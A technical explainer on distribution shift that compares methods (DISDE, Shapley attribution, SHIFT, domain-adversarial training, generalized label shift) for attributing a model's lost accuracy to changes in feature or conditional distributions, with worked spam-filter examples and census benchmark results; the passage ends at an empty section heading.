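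attribution to P(Y|X) = sum over all x of s(x) × (r_Q(x) − r_P(x))

Changing P(X) first means averaging over the target (s = Q), while changing P(Y|X) first means averaging over the source (s = P). The two best-known methods for attributing lost accuracy correspond to other choices of s.

### Distribution shift decomposition

Neither P nor Q works as the averaging distribution if it contains feature values that the other lacks, because one of the two conditional risks is then undefined. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by comparing the conditional risks over a shared distribution S, which is concentrated on feature values that are common in both datasets:

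s(x) is proportional to P(x) Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.2/0.7 = 0.143 for emails without a link and 0.5 × 0.8/1.3 = 0.308 for emails with one. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the shared distribution, with probability 0.317 for emails without a link and 0.683 for emails with one.

The method, distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), goes from source to target in three steps. It first moves the features from P(X) to S, then changes P(Y|X), and finally moves the features from S to Q(X):

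| Step | Error before | Error after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P(X) to S, with source Y given X** | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| **Source to target Y given X, over S** | 0.200 | 0.405 | 0.205 |
| **S to Q(X), with target Y given X** | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.035 |

The differences always add up to the total change in risk, because each step starts where the last one ended.

Cai and colleagues suggest a remedy for each term. A large first term means the target has more of the cases that were already hard in the source, so reweighting the training data may be enough. A large second term may call for new labels from the target or additional features. A large third term means the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training, which calls for data on those cases.

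Nobody has a sample from S, but weighting the two existing samples can imitate one. The weights are proportional to Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)) for source examples and P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)) for target examples. The first is the probability that an example came from the target in an equal mixture of the two datasets, so the kind of classifier used for importance weighting can estimate both. (If the datasets differ in size, its probabilities need a correction first.)

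In the example, target emails get a weight of 0.714 without a link and 0.385 with one. Their weighted error is

(0.2 × 0.714 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.385 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.714 + 0.8 × 0.385) = 0.405

as in the table. Before rescaling, no weight can exceed 1, whereas the ordinary density ratio Q(x)/P(x) can be arbitrarily large. The method needs labels from the target, but only enough to measure the model's loss there, not enough to train a new model.

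### Two experiments with age selection

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on US census data from 2018, using random forests to predict whether a person has a job. In two of their experiments, they selected the training data by age and used the general population as the target. People up to 25 are easy to classify because most are still in school. The first three rows give the terms in percentage points of lost accuracy:

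| | Training only on people up to 25 | Over-sampling people up to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **P(X) to S** | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| **Y given X** | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| **S to Q(X)** | 17.2 | 5.2 |
| **Target accuracy** | 66% | 69% |
| **Remedy** | collecting data on all ages | reweighting the training data |
| **Target accuracy afterwards** | 73% | 80% |

The standard errors of the terms were about one percentage point or less. DISDE attributed almost none of the lost accuracy to P(Y|X), which is correct because selecting people by age, one of the features, changes only P(X).

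The terms are less useful for choosing a remedy. In the second experiment, the third term was still more than twice the first, which would call for new data under the interpretation above. Cai and colleagues chose reweighting because the first term had grown and the training data included people of all ages. They also warn that the division between the two feature terms may not be meaningful. Reweighting reached 80% while new data on all ages reached only 73%, which is also puzzling because both models were tested on the general population.

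### Shapley values over a causal graph

Zhang and colleagues deal with order dependence by averaging over all orders using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation among players. The players are the factors of the joint distribution according to a causal graph. If X causes Y, the factors are P(X) and P(Y|X). With more variables, each factor is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes.

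A coalition is a set of factors that take their target form while the rest keep their source form. Its value is the resulting change in the model's risk. The Shapley value of a factor is the change in risk when it joins the factors that come before it, averaged over all orders. In the example:

- P(X) gets (0 + 0.09)/2 = 0.045.
- P(Y|X) gets (0.24 + 0.15)/2 = 0.195.

With two factors, this is the same as choosing an even mixture of P and Q for s. In that mixture, 65% of emails have a link, which gives 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195.

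Nobody has data from the distributions that most coalitions describe, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the risks under them by weighting source examples. Each example's weight is the product of the density ratios of the factors in the coalition. When only P(Y|X) changes, an ordinary email with a link has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and spam without a link has weight 1. The rule "Y equals X" misclassifies both kinds, and each has probability 0.1 under the source, so the estimated error is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. For complex features, two classifiers estimate each conditional ratio. One predicts which dataset an example came from using a variable and its causes, and the other uses only the causes. The ratio is the first classifier's odds divided by the second's.

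The attributions add up to the total change in risk, and a factor that hasn't changed gets zero. Swapping source and target only reverses the signs. This doesn't hold when the factors are changed in a fixed order. For example, changing P(X) first attributes 0.24 to P(Y|X) when going from source to target, but −0.15 when going from target to source.

The approach builds on *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which attributes a change in a distribution, not in a model's loss, to the factors of a causal graph. Zhang and colleagues show the difference with the linear predictor φx and squared loss. The mean of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂, and the slope of the relation between X and Y changes from θ₁ to θ₂. If σ² is the variance of X, the Shapley attributions are

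P(X): ½ (μ₂² − μ₁²) × ((θ₁ − φ)² + (θ₂ − φ)²)

P(Y|X): (σ² + ½μ₁² + ½μ₂²) × ((θ₂ − φ)² − (θ₁ − φ)²)

The second is negative if the new slope is closer to φ than the old one, which means the concept shift helped the model. The first contains θ₂ because P(X) gets half of the interaction. The earlier method's measure for P(X), (μ₂ − μ₁)²/(2σ²), is never negative, and it is the same for every predictor because it doesn't contain φ.

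### Experiments with Shapley attribution

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on shifts they had created. In one test, they generated images of faces from nine attributes, such as age and wearing lipstick, with a known causal graph. They changed between one and six of the nine mechanisms and counted how many of the changed mechanisms were among those with the largest attributions. The method found the changed mechanism every time when there was only one, an average of 72% of them when there were two, and 91% when there were six. Random guessing would average 11%, 22% and 67%, so the result for six is closer to chance than the other two. Some misses are expected, because a mechanism can change without affecting the model's accuracy.

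They then simulated moving their model of deaths in intensive care from hospitals in the Midwestern United States to hospitals in the South, using only 250 Southern patients. The model's training data lacked some of the older patients. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 (29.5%) of that rise to the age distribution. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data improved the score in the South by 10.8% and reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the combined data or on the Southern patients alone. The experiment shows that the method can find a known cause, but nobody knows how much the other factors truly contributed.

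One study used Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, to train a classifier on each hospital's images and test it at the other four. It attributed most of the lost accuracy to a change in P(X), the distribution of images. This fits earlier findings that adapting models to unlabelled target images helps on this dataset, but it depends on the study's assumption that the image causes the label.

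Sampling error can be large. In a simulation where the exact attribution to P(Y|X) was 0.169, the estimate was typically off by about 0.17 with 5,000 examples, 0.12 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 50,000. These figures are for XGBoost, the classifier Zhang and colleagues used to estimate the weights in their main experiments.

### Sensitivity to the shared distribution and the support

Cai and colleagues mention two alternatives for S. One is proportional to the smaller of P(x) and Q(x). The other keeps only feature values whose probabilities in the two datasets differ by less than a chosen factor, and weights them by P(x) + Q(x). For the spam example, the possible attributions are:

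| Distribution used for the comparison | P(X) | Y given X |
|---|---|---|
| **Target (P(X) changes first)** | 0 | 0.24 |
| **Source (Y given X changes first)** | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| **Even mixture (Shapley)** | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| **Shared distribution (DISDE)** | 0.035 | 0.205 |
| **Smaller of the two probabilities** | 0.026 | 0.214 |
| **Only values within a factor of two** | −0.06 | 0.30 |

In every row, most of the rise is attributed to the change in P(Y|X). Cai and colleagues also found that their qualitative conclusions in the census experiments were not very sensitive to the choice. The last row differs most from the others because it compares only emails with a link, and P(Y|X) changed only for those emails. Cai and colleagues call the cut-off arbitrary.

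The two methods differ more when the supports don't match. Zhang and colleagues' weights are finite only if the source's support includes the target's, so someone who had trained only on people up to 25 could not use them. DISDE needs only some overlap, but its Y|X term then covers only feature values that both datasets contain. In the first age experiment, the term covered only people up to 25. If the relation between the features and employment had also changed among older people, DISDE would have counted the resulting errors in the third term, as a feature shift. A small Y|X term therefore doesn't rule out a change in that relation at feature values the datasets don't share.

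The transport method in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* doesn't require the source and target distributions to overlap, but it bounds the target risk instead of dividing the actual loss between the marginal and conditional parts.

### Label shift and the choice of factorisation

Both methods give misleading results if the factorisation doesn't match how the data shifted. When the label shift raises the share of spam from 50% to 80%, the error of the filter that never marks anything as spam also rises from 50% to 80%, entirely because there is more spam. But with the factorisation P(X) P(Y|X), the Shapley method attributes 0.206 of the 0.30 increase to P(Y|X), and DISDE attributes 0.205. Someone who read this as a change in what counts as spam might pay for thousands of new labels, when correcting the old model for the new share of spam would be enough.

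The attributions can be nonzero even when no accuracy has been lost. The rule "predict Y = X" is wrong 20% of the time both before and after this label shift, but the Shapley method attributes +0.04 to P(Y|X) and −0.04 to P(X).

Both methods give the right answer when the joint distribution is factored as P(Y)P(X | Y). For DISDE, this means using Y in place of X in every formula. The conditional risk given the label doesn't change, so the middle term is zero and the other two add up to 0.30. For the Shapley method, it means using a graph in which Y causes X. But we can't tell from the lost accuracy alone which factorisation to use, as the earlier linear example with two causal directions illustrated.

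Zhang and colleagues also tested their method with a deliberately wrong causal graph. They changed only P(Y|X) in data where X causes Y. With the correct graph, the method attributed none of the performance change to P(X). With the arrow reversed, it attributed part of the change to P(Y) and part to P(X|Y). They argue that this attribution may still be meaningful but is less succinct, because one real change appears as two.

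Shapley attributions also depend on how finely the graph divides the data. Suppose links become more common only if two earlier variables both change, such as the email program and a company's marketing policy. There are then three players, and P(Y|X) comes last in a third of the orders. It gets 0.24 in those orders and 0.15 in the rest, so its attribution averages 0.18 instead of the 0.195 it gets when P(X) is a single player, even though the emails and the predictor are the same.

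### Attribution to single variables

Knowing that P(X) is responsible often isn't enough to choose a repair when a model has dozens of features. If the full causal graph is known, the Shapley method can attribute a share of the lost accuracy to each variable, but the number of combinations doubles with every factor. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares it with changing the factors in a single order that follows the graph from causes to effects. For ten factors, the Shapley method involves 1,024 combinations, while the single order needs nine intermediate steps. In the spam example, if X causes Y, the single order changes P(X) first and so attributes the whole interaction to P(Y|X). Feng, Singh and colleagues also change the features first in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024). They compare their approach to the Oaxaca–Blinder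 decomposition, which economists use to divide an income gap between two groups into a part due to different characteristics and a part due to different outcomes for the same characteristics.

Some methods explain changes in a quantity other than accuracy. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes a Shapley method for changes in a variable's mean, which again requires a correct causal graph. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's loan approval rate, and needs no graph. It uses a decision tree to divide the data into subgroups, then applies the Shapley method to the probabilities at each branch. For example, predicted house prices in low-income and high-income areas of California differed by $60,400 on average, and two branches accounted for more than half of the difference.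 High-income areas had more houses with over six rooms, and fewer of these houses had more than one bedroom. Since predictions depend only on the features, the method needs no labels but covers only changes in P(X).

Feng and colleagues do explain accuracy, without a full causal graph. They divide the features into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and the rest, such as diagnoses. They first divide the lost accuracy among the baseline variables, the other features given the baseline, and the label given all features. For the last two parts, they ask how well a change involving only certain variables would explain where accuracy was lost. The score is

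1 − average of (hypothetical change − actual change)² / average of (actual change)²

In the spam example, the change in P(Y|X) raises the error by 0.3 for emails with a link and doesn't affect the others. A hypothetical change that raised the error by 0.24 for every email would match the average but score only 0.8, because it assigns some of the loss to emails without a link. A Shapley average over sets of variables then gives each variable's importance. These numbers are shares of explained variation, not percentage points of lost accuracy.

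Feng and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy fell from 70% for general patients to 53% for patients with heart failure, mainly because of differences in the features. Nearly all variables had different averages in the two groups, so comparing averages did little to identify the cause. Their method singled out two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and the other to mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

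Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, point out that an average can hide a large loss in one group. Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than a chosen tolerance, separately for changes in P(X) and in P(Y|X). If so, it tests whether a change involving only a few variables could explain the loss, and flags those variables if the test doesn't reject that explanation. A test with little power can also fail to reject a wrong explanation, so a flag doesn't establish that those variables explain the loss, and it needs follow-up.

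One such lead revealed a data error. A readmission model lost 6.1 percentage points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to one that serves mostly disadvantaged patients, and 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both kinds of shift. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After they corrected the variable, changes in P(X) no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup, so this part of the problem required no reweighting or relabelling.

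How lost accuracy is attributed depends on which explanations a method includes. Feng and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both studied models that predict public health insurance coverage, trained on data from Nebraska and tested in Louisiana. Feng and colleagues attributed most of the drop in accuracy, from 84% to 66%, to P(Y|X) and found that income was by far the most important variable. Singh and colleagues sorted the variables into five categories and found that demographics could explain the losses from both kinds of shift. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Feng and colleagues used age, sex and race as baseline variables and their method ranks only the others, so it could not have singled out demographics.

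## How the choice of features changes the split

A dataset's features include only what someone chose to record, so a change in an unrecorded variable can appear as a change in P(Y|X). The same shift can therefore be marginal for one set of features and conditional for another.

### Unrecorded variables

Let X be a person's age group, Y whether they have a job, and C whether they have a degree. If the dataset leaves out C, then P(Y|X) is an average over it:

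P(y|x) = sum over all c of P(c|x) P(y|x,c)

Suppose that in one age group, 90% of people with a degree and 30% of people without one have a job. In the source, 30% of the group have a degree, so

P(Y=1|x) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48

In the target, 70% have a degree, and the same formula gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. This is a concept shift for anyone who sees only X and Y, but people of the same age and education are as likely to have a job as before, so how Y arises has not changed.

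If the dataset includes C, the features are the pair (X,C). P(Y|X,C) is the same in the source and the target, and only P(X,C) differs, so the concept shift has become a covariate shift. This shift also does much less harm. Without C, the best prediction for this age group in the source is "no job", which is right 52% of the time there and 28% in the target. With C, a model can predict a job for people with a degree and no job for the rest, which is right 76% of the time in the source and 84% in the target.

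The change in P(Y=1|x) is the effect of C times the change in its share, which is (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24. An unrecorded variable therefore causes a concept shift only if both the variable helps predict the label once X is known and the variable's distribution given X changes.

Recording C increases the measured shift. Within this age group, the KL divergence between source and target is 0.119 nats for Y alone and 0.339 nats for C and Y together. By the chain rule, adding a feature can never reduce this divergence. The larger shift is still easier to handle, because handling it requires no new labels.

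Likewise, in the bulk-mailing example, if the filter also records whether an email is part of a bulk mailing, P(Y|X) stays the same when bulk mailings become more common, so the shift is a covariate shift.

In a trivial sense, adding a feature can always remove the difference in P(Y|X) between source and target. Let C be the name of the dataset that an example comes from. The source and target share no value of C, so there is no shared value at which P(Y|X,C) could differ. But the source has no examples with the target's value of C, so a model trained on the source can't learn what to predict there. A useful extra feature must take the same values in both datasets, only at different rates.

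### Education and English proficiency

Cai and colleagues tested this with the census data from their age experiments. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated, but withheld education from the features. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Their decomposition, DISDE, attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop to P(Y|X) and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two feature terms, with standard errors of about one point. After they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

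The diagnosis was correct, but Cai and colleagues already knew which variable was missing. An analyst who saw only the 6.3 points would have to guess. The nine-point gain also combines a narrower gap between the states with better prediction overall, because education helps predict employment in any state, including West Virginia. Separating the two effects requires knowing how much the gap narrowed.

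In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, trained in California and tested in Puerto Rico. They searched for the groups of people for whom P(Y|X) differed most between the two places and found college graduates in management, business and education. They suspected language was the reason, because such jobs usually require good communication skills and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking. The dataset had no language feature, but the census survey behind it recorded English proficiency, so they added that as a feature named "ENG".

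Adding English proficiency as a feature shrank the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points and raised accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.4% to 79.7%. Accuracy in California must therefore have stayed almost the same, at 81.7% before and 81.8% after. A developer who chose features by how much they improved accuracy in California would have had no reason to include English proficiency.

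The feature significantly improved accuracy in Puerto Rico for all 22 algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried, but did not significantly improve it when they moved the models from California to South Dakota, so which features are missing depends on the target.

### When the variable remains hidden

Sometimes C cannot be recorded in the target. In *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders via Observed Concepts and Proxies*, Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues study a hidden variable that affects both features and label, and whose distribution changes. They point out that neither covariate shift nor label shift then holds. They show that, when all variables are discrete, unlabelled target data can still determine the best target predictor, together with additional variables, called concepts and proxies, that are recorded only in the source.

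A simpler version of the problem shows why this is possible. Suppose we know which emails are bulk mailings in the source data but not in the target data. In the source, 90% of bulk emails and 10% of others contain a link. If these rates haven't changed and 74% of target emails contain a link, the share b of bulk mailings in the target satisfies 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.74, so b = 0.8. The new P(Y|X) then follows from the averaging formula. This is the label-shift method with the hidden variable in place of the label, and it depends on similar assumptions.

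*When Shift Happens* (2025) argues that such hidden variables are prevalent in real tabular benchmarks. In its experiments, adding informative features improved accuracy on new data even when the features did not cause the label. The paper offers this as an explanation for why models do better out of distribution when they use all available features, and why ordinary training can match or beat methods designed for OOD data. Many of those methods look for features whose relation to the label is stable. According to the paper, a changing hidden variable undermines that search, whereas extra features can carry information about the variable.

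But an extra feature can also introduce a concept shift. Take the swapped association between links and spam, with capitals in the subject line as a second feature whose rate stays the same for each combination of link and label. The table compares the best source predictor for each set of features:

| Features in X | P(X) | Y given X | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Link** | same | changes | 80% | 20% |
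| **Capitals** | same | same | 75% | 75% |
| **Link and capitals** | changes | changes | 82% | 43% |

With capitals as the only feature, the target isn't out of distribution. Using both features gives the highest source accuracy, but far lower target accuracy than capitals alone. Whether to add a feature therefore depends on whether it accounts for what has changed, as English proficiency did, or is itself what has changed, as the link is here. Source data is not enough to determine which case applies.

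### Domain-adversarial training

A neural network makes its own features. Its early layers turn the input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called a representation, and the last layer predicts the label from it. P(Y|φ(X)) is again an average, here of P(Y|X) over all inputs with the same representation. The information φ discards acts like the unrecorded variable C, so a covariate shift in X can become a concept shift in φ(X).

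Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) are a popular method for adapting a model with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They have three parts, trained together:

- The feature extractor computes φ(x).
- The classifier predicts the label from φ(x), and training lowers its loss on the source.
- The discriminator predicts from φ(x) whether an example came from the source or the target.

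Training adjusts the discriminator to lower its loss, and the feature extractor to raise that loss while lowering the classifier's. If this succeeds, φ(X) has nearly the same distribution in both datasets. DANN is motivated by the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues, and reduces the bound's first two terms, the source risk and the distance between the feature distributions. It can't measure the third term, the lowest joint error λ, without target labels, and λ may rise as φ changes.

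Cai and colleagues used DISDE to find out why DANN fails to help on a set of satellite images. The task is to classify how people use a piece of land or a building. The training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of world regions. Cai and colleagues put each network's own representation in place of X and obtained these terms, in percentage points of lost accuracy:

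| | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| **φ(X), source to shared distribution** | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| **Y given φ(X)** | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| **φ(X), shared distribution to target** | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| **Total** | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN reduced the loss attributed to the features from 7.4 to 1.7 points, as intended. But the loss attributed to P(Y|φ(X)) rose by almost as much, and DANN was no more accurate on the target than ordinary training. The images and labels were the same for both networks, so the difference in the split must come from the representation.

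The standard errors, all 0.4 points or less, understate the uncertainty in the division. Cai and colleagues used logistic regression to tell source from target representations. If the classifier misses a difference in φ(X), DISDE counts the resulting loss in the middle term. DANN trains φ(X) to make such differences hard to detect, so some of the 5.29 points could come from them.

### Why aligned features can fail

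Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which alignment makes a solvable problem unsolvable. In this example, which also appears in the discussion of support mismatch, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 (label 1 above −0.5), target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 (label 1 below 1.5), and one rule labels every input correctly.

Now let φ add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so they align perfectly. But source examples have label 1 above 0.5, and target examples have label 1 below it. For instance, φ maps both −0.25, which has label 1, and 1.75, which has label 0, to 0.75. Any prediction at a given point is right for one dataset and wrong for the other, so every classifier's source and target errors sum to 1, and λ in the error bound rises from 0 to 1.

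The alignment would have worked if φ had instead replaced each target input x with 2 − x. The target features would still lie evenly between 0 and 1, but they would have label 1 above 0.5, like the source. Both versions of φ allow zero source error and match the feature distributions exactly, but the earlier one leads to a target error of 100% and this one to 0%. Choosing between them requires target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, written at about the same time, similarly concludes that successful adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about unobservable quantities. It also derives a bound on the target risk that accounts for the information lost when φ isn't invertible.

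In this example, half of the examples have label 1 in both datasets. When the label shares differ, perfect alignment rules out perfect prediction altogether, whichever φ is used. The classifier's predictions depend only on φ(X). If φ(X) has the same distribution in both datasets, so do the predictions, but the true labels don't. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for two labels:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_φ)²

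D_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured in bits) between the two label marginals, and D_φ is the same distance between the two distributions of φ(X). The lower bound on the combined error applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_φ, and it rises as D_φ decreases. The bound still applies when each dataset has its own φ.

This lower bound is small in practice. If the share of spam rises from 50% to 80%, D_Y² is 0.073, so with perfect alignment the two errors sum to at least 0.037. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest, and a direct count gives a much higher one. A filter with perfectly aligned features marks the same share s of emails as spam in both datasets. Its error is at least |s − 0.5| in the source and |s − 0.8| in the target, so the errors sum to at least 0.3, even if the original features determine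 the label exactly. Both bounds are zero in the first example, where the label shares are equal, so neither explains it.

They also trained DANN to transfer between three digit-image datasets with different label shares (MNIST, USPS and SVHN). In the four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the different label shares caused the decline, because matching the wrong classes with each other, as in the constructed example, could produce the same curve.

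### Generalized label shift

Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, responded by changing what the representation has to achieve. Instead of requiring φ(X) to have the same distribution overall, they require it to have the same distribution within each class:

P(φ(X)|Y) = Q(φ(X)|Y)

Generalized label shift is label shift in the features φ that a network computes. For each label, the features have the same distribution in both datasets, but the label shares may differ. For example, handwritten digits from two collections look different as images, but the contours of a 7 might look much the same in both. For synthetic and real photographs, ordinary label shift fails because the two sets of images don't overlap, but a suitable φ could still satisfy the generalized version. If a single rule gives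 the correct label for every input in both datasets, a φ that outputs that label also satisfies the condition, so the condition is compatible with perfect accuracy even when the label shares differ.

The condition alone is weak, since a constant φ also satisfies it. Its value comes from combining it with low source error. Under generalized label shift, the classifier has the same error rate within each class in both datasets. Its overall error is an average of these rates, weighted by the label shares, so it can't exceed the rate for the worst class, whatever the shares are. Therefore

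source error + target error ≤ 2 × (highest error rate of any class in the source)

In the running example, the rule "Y equals X" is wrong for 20% of spam and 20% of ordinary mail. Its error rates before and after the share of spam rises from 50% to 80% therefore sum to 0.4, exactly the limit. A constant classifier is wrong about every example of at least one class, so its limit is 2, which no two error rates can exceed.

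A second bound covers cases where the condition holds only approximately. With k classes,

|source error − target error| ≤ L × (highest class error rate in the source) + 2(k − 1)Δ

L is the sum of the absolute differences between the source and target label shares, and Δ is the largest difference between source and target in how often the classifier mistakes one particular class for another. This bound follows the factorisation P(Y) P(X|Y), so unlike the bounds in terms of P(X) and P(Y|X), it doesn't involve the unknown relation between φ(X) and the label in the target.

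Without target labels, nobody can compare the two distributions of φ(X) within each class directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore use a consequence of the condition. If w(y) = Q(y)/P(y), the target's feature distribution must match the reweighted source:

Q(φ(X)) = sum over all y of w(y) P(φ(X), y)

Their algorithms train the discriminator to distinguish target examples from source examples weighted in this way. They estimate w with the confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues, constraining the weights to be non-negative and the weighted label shares to sum to 1. After each pass through the data, they update w by averaging the new estimate with the old one.

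The estimate of w is valid only if φ already satisfies generalized label shift, but w is also supposed to help φ satisfy it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove two results about when generalized label shift holds, both of which assume something about target labels. The first is that matching the reweighted features is enough if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and these regions are the same in both datasets. The second is that generalized label shift holds if the reweighted features match and the source and target errors are both zero.

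Otherwise, every target prediction can be wrong, as in the constructed example. Its label shares are equal, so the correct weights are 1, and the confusion matrix of a perfect source classifier also gives weights of 1. The reweighted features match exactly, but the matching procedure pairs the wrong classes. Generalized label shift thus removes the obstacle of unequal label shares but does not prevent this mispairing.

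Across 100 tasks with different label shares, reweighting improved DANN by 6.55% on average and CDAN, a variant whose discriminator also receives the classifier's predictions, by 2.25%. These gains were about four fifths of those obtained with the true weights instead of estimated ones, which were 8.14% and 2.81%. The improvements were largest where the label shares differed most, as the theory predicts.

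### When a representation is unnecessary

Tasche (2026) questions whether one needs to learn φ. Suppose φ is sufficient under both source and target, meaning it keeps everything in X that helps predict Y. Tasche proves that if φ(X) and Y then satisfy generalized label shift, X and Y are related by a factorizable joint shift. Earlier work had shown this for classification, and the new proof also covers numerical labels. The result also holds more generally, since a factorizable joint shift between φ(X) and Y implies one between X and Y.

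The density ratio has the form u(x) v(y) with v(y) = Q(y)/P(y), so the posterior formula for ordinary label shift applies, and it doesn't involve the representation φ. Tasche therefore suggests estimating the label shares with the EM algorithm and correcting the source model's probabilities, without using the representation. Since representation learning aims to preserve predictive power, Tasche expects sufficiency to hold at least approximately.

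That expectation fails when φ works by discarding a feature that is informative but unstable. With swapped links and stable capitals, a φ that keeps only capitals satisfies generalized label shift, but it isn't sufficient because links still help to predict spam. The shift in the full features isn't factorizable. EM estimates that 59% of target emails are spam when applied to both features, and exactly 50%, the true share, when applied to capitals alone. The corrected model that uses both features gives an email with a link and no capitals a 72% chance of being spam, when the true figure is 10%.

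Tasche's result also assumes that the target's support lies within the source's. A shift from synthetic to real photographs violates this assumption, and it is one of the cases for which Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed generalized label shift. The synthetic images don't determine P(Y|X) for real photographs, so EM has no source P(Y|X) to correct, and any transfer has to use a representation that both kinds of image share.

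## Which part dominates in real data

Researchers have applied these decompositions to many pairs of labelled datasets to find out which part of a shift usually reduces accuracy the most. The clearest results are for tabular data, where each example is a row of attributes, such as a person's age and occupation. Large drops in accuracy on this data have come mostly from changes in P(Y|X). There is less evidence for images and text, and some of it suggests that changes in P(X) matter more.

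### The WhyShift survey

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the conference version of the study in which Wang and colleagues added English proficiency to a model of incomes. It introduces WhyShift, a testbed built from five tabular datasets. Three come from the US census, and the models predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, has changed address or has public health insurance. The other two cover traffic, and the models predict whether an accident is severe or whether a taxi ride lasts at least 30 minutes.

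Earlier tabular benchmarks often compared groups by sex and race, for example by training on white men and testing on non-white women. To see whether the best model for one group was still nearly the best for another, Liu and colleagues calculated the relative regret:

relative regret = (target error of the best source model / lowest achievable target error) − 1

In the running example, this value is 0.2/0.2 − 1 = 0 for the covariate shift and 0.8/0.2 − 1 = 3 for the swapped table. The value was small in the five group comparisons they checked, which suggests that P(Y|X) differed little between the groups. They therefore built their own testbed mainly from differences between places and years.

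Liu and colleagues concentrated on seven settings, each with one source. For incomes, the source is California and the targets are 50 other parts of the United States. Six settings use natural differences and together give 169 source–target pairs. In the seventh, they created a covariate shift among Californians by drawing 80% of the source from people aged 25 or younger and 80% of the target from older people. They trained 22 algorithms in 200 configurations each and used DISDE to divide up the accuracy lost by the best XGBoost model.

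Among the pairs that lost more than 8 percentage points, the shift in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The main text implies that all 169 pairs lost this much, but according to the appendix, 169 is the number before that selection. The percentages support the appendix, because no whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2% (147 gives 87.0% and 148 gives 87.6%). Only a total of 47, 94 or 141 pairs could produce both percentages.

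The introduction instead gives a figure of 80% for pairs that lose accuracy "primarily" through P(Y|X). It doesn't define "primarily", so the 87.2% figure, which has an explicit threshold, is more useful. Namkoong's slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, repeat the 80%. In the abstract of a 2024 revision, Wang and colleagues still call changes in P(Y|X) the most prevalent kind but give no percentage.

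Liu and colleagues picked one target per setting to illustrate the range. R² is the share of the variation in the models' target accuracy that a straight line through their source accuracy accounts for:

| Source and target | Prediction | Points lost | Due to Y given X | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York City to Bogotá** | long taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| **California to Puerto Rico** | high income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
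| **Mississippi to Hawaii** | change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| **Nebraska to Louisiana** | public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| **California to Oregon** | severe accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| **New York, 2010 to 2017** | public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| **Younger to older Californians** | high income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Taxi rides that look alike in the data can take longer in one city than in another, so a model trained in New York gives wrong answers in Bogotá even for familiar kinds of ride. The older Californians, by contrast, live in the same state economy as the younger ones, and the model loses accuracy only because the test data include more people of an age that was rare in training. Among the natural shifts, changes in P(X) dominated only in comparisons between years.

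### Selection, attribution and missing variables

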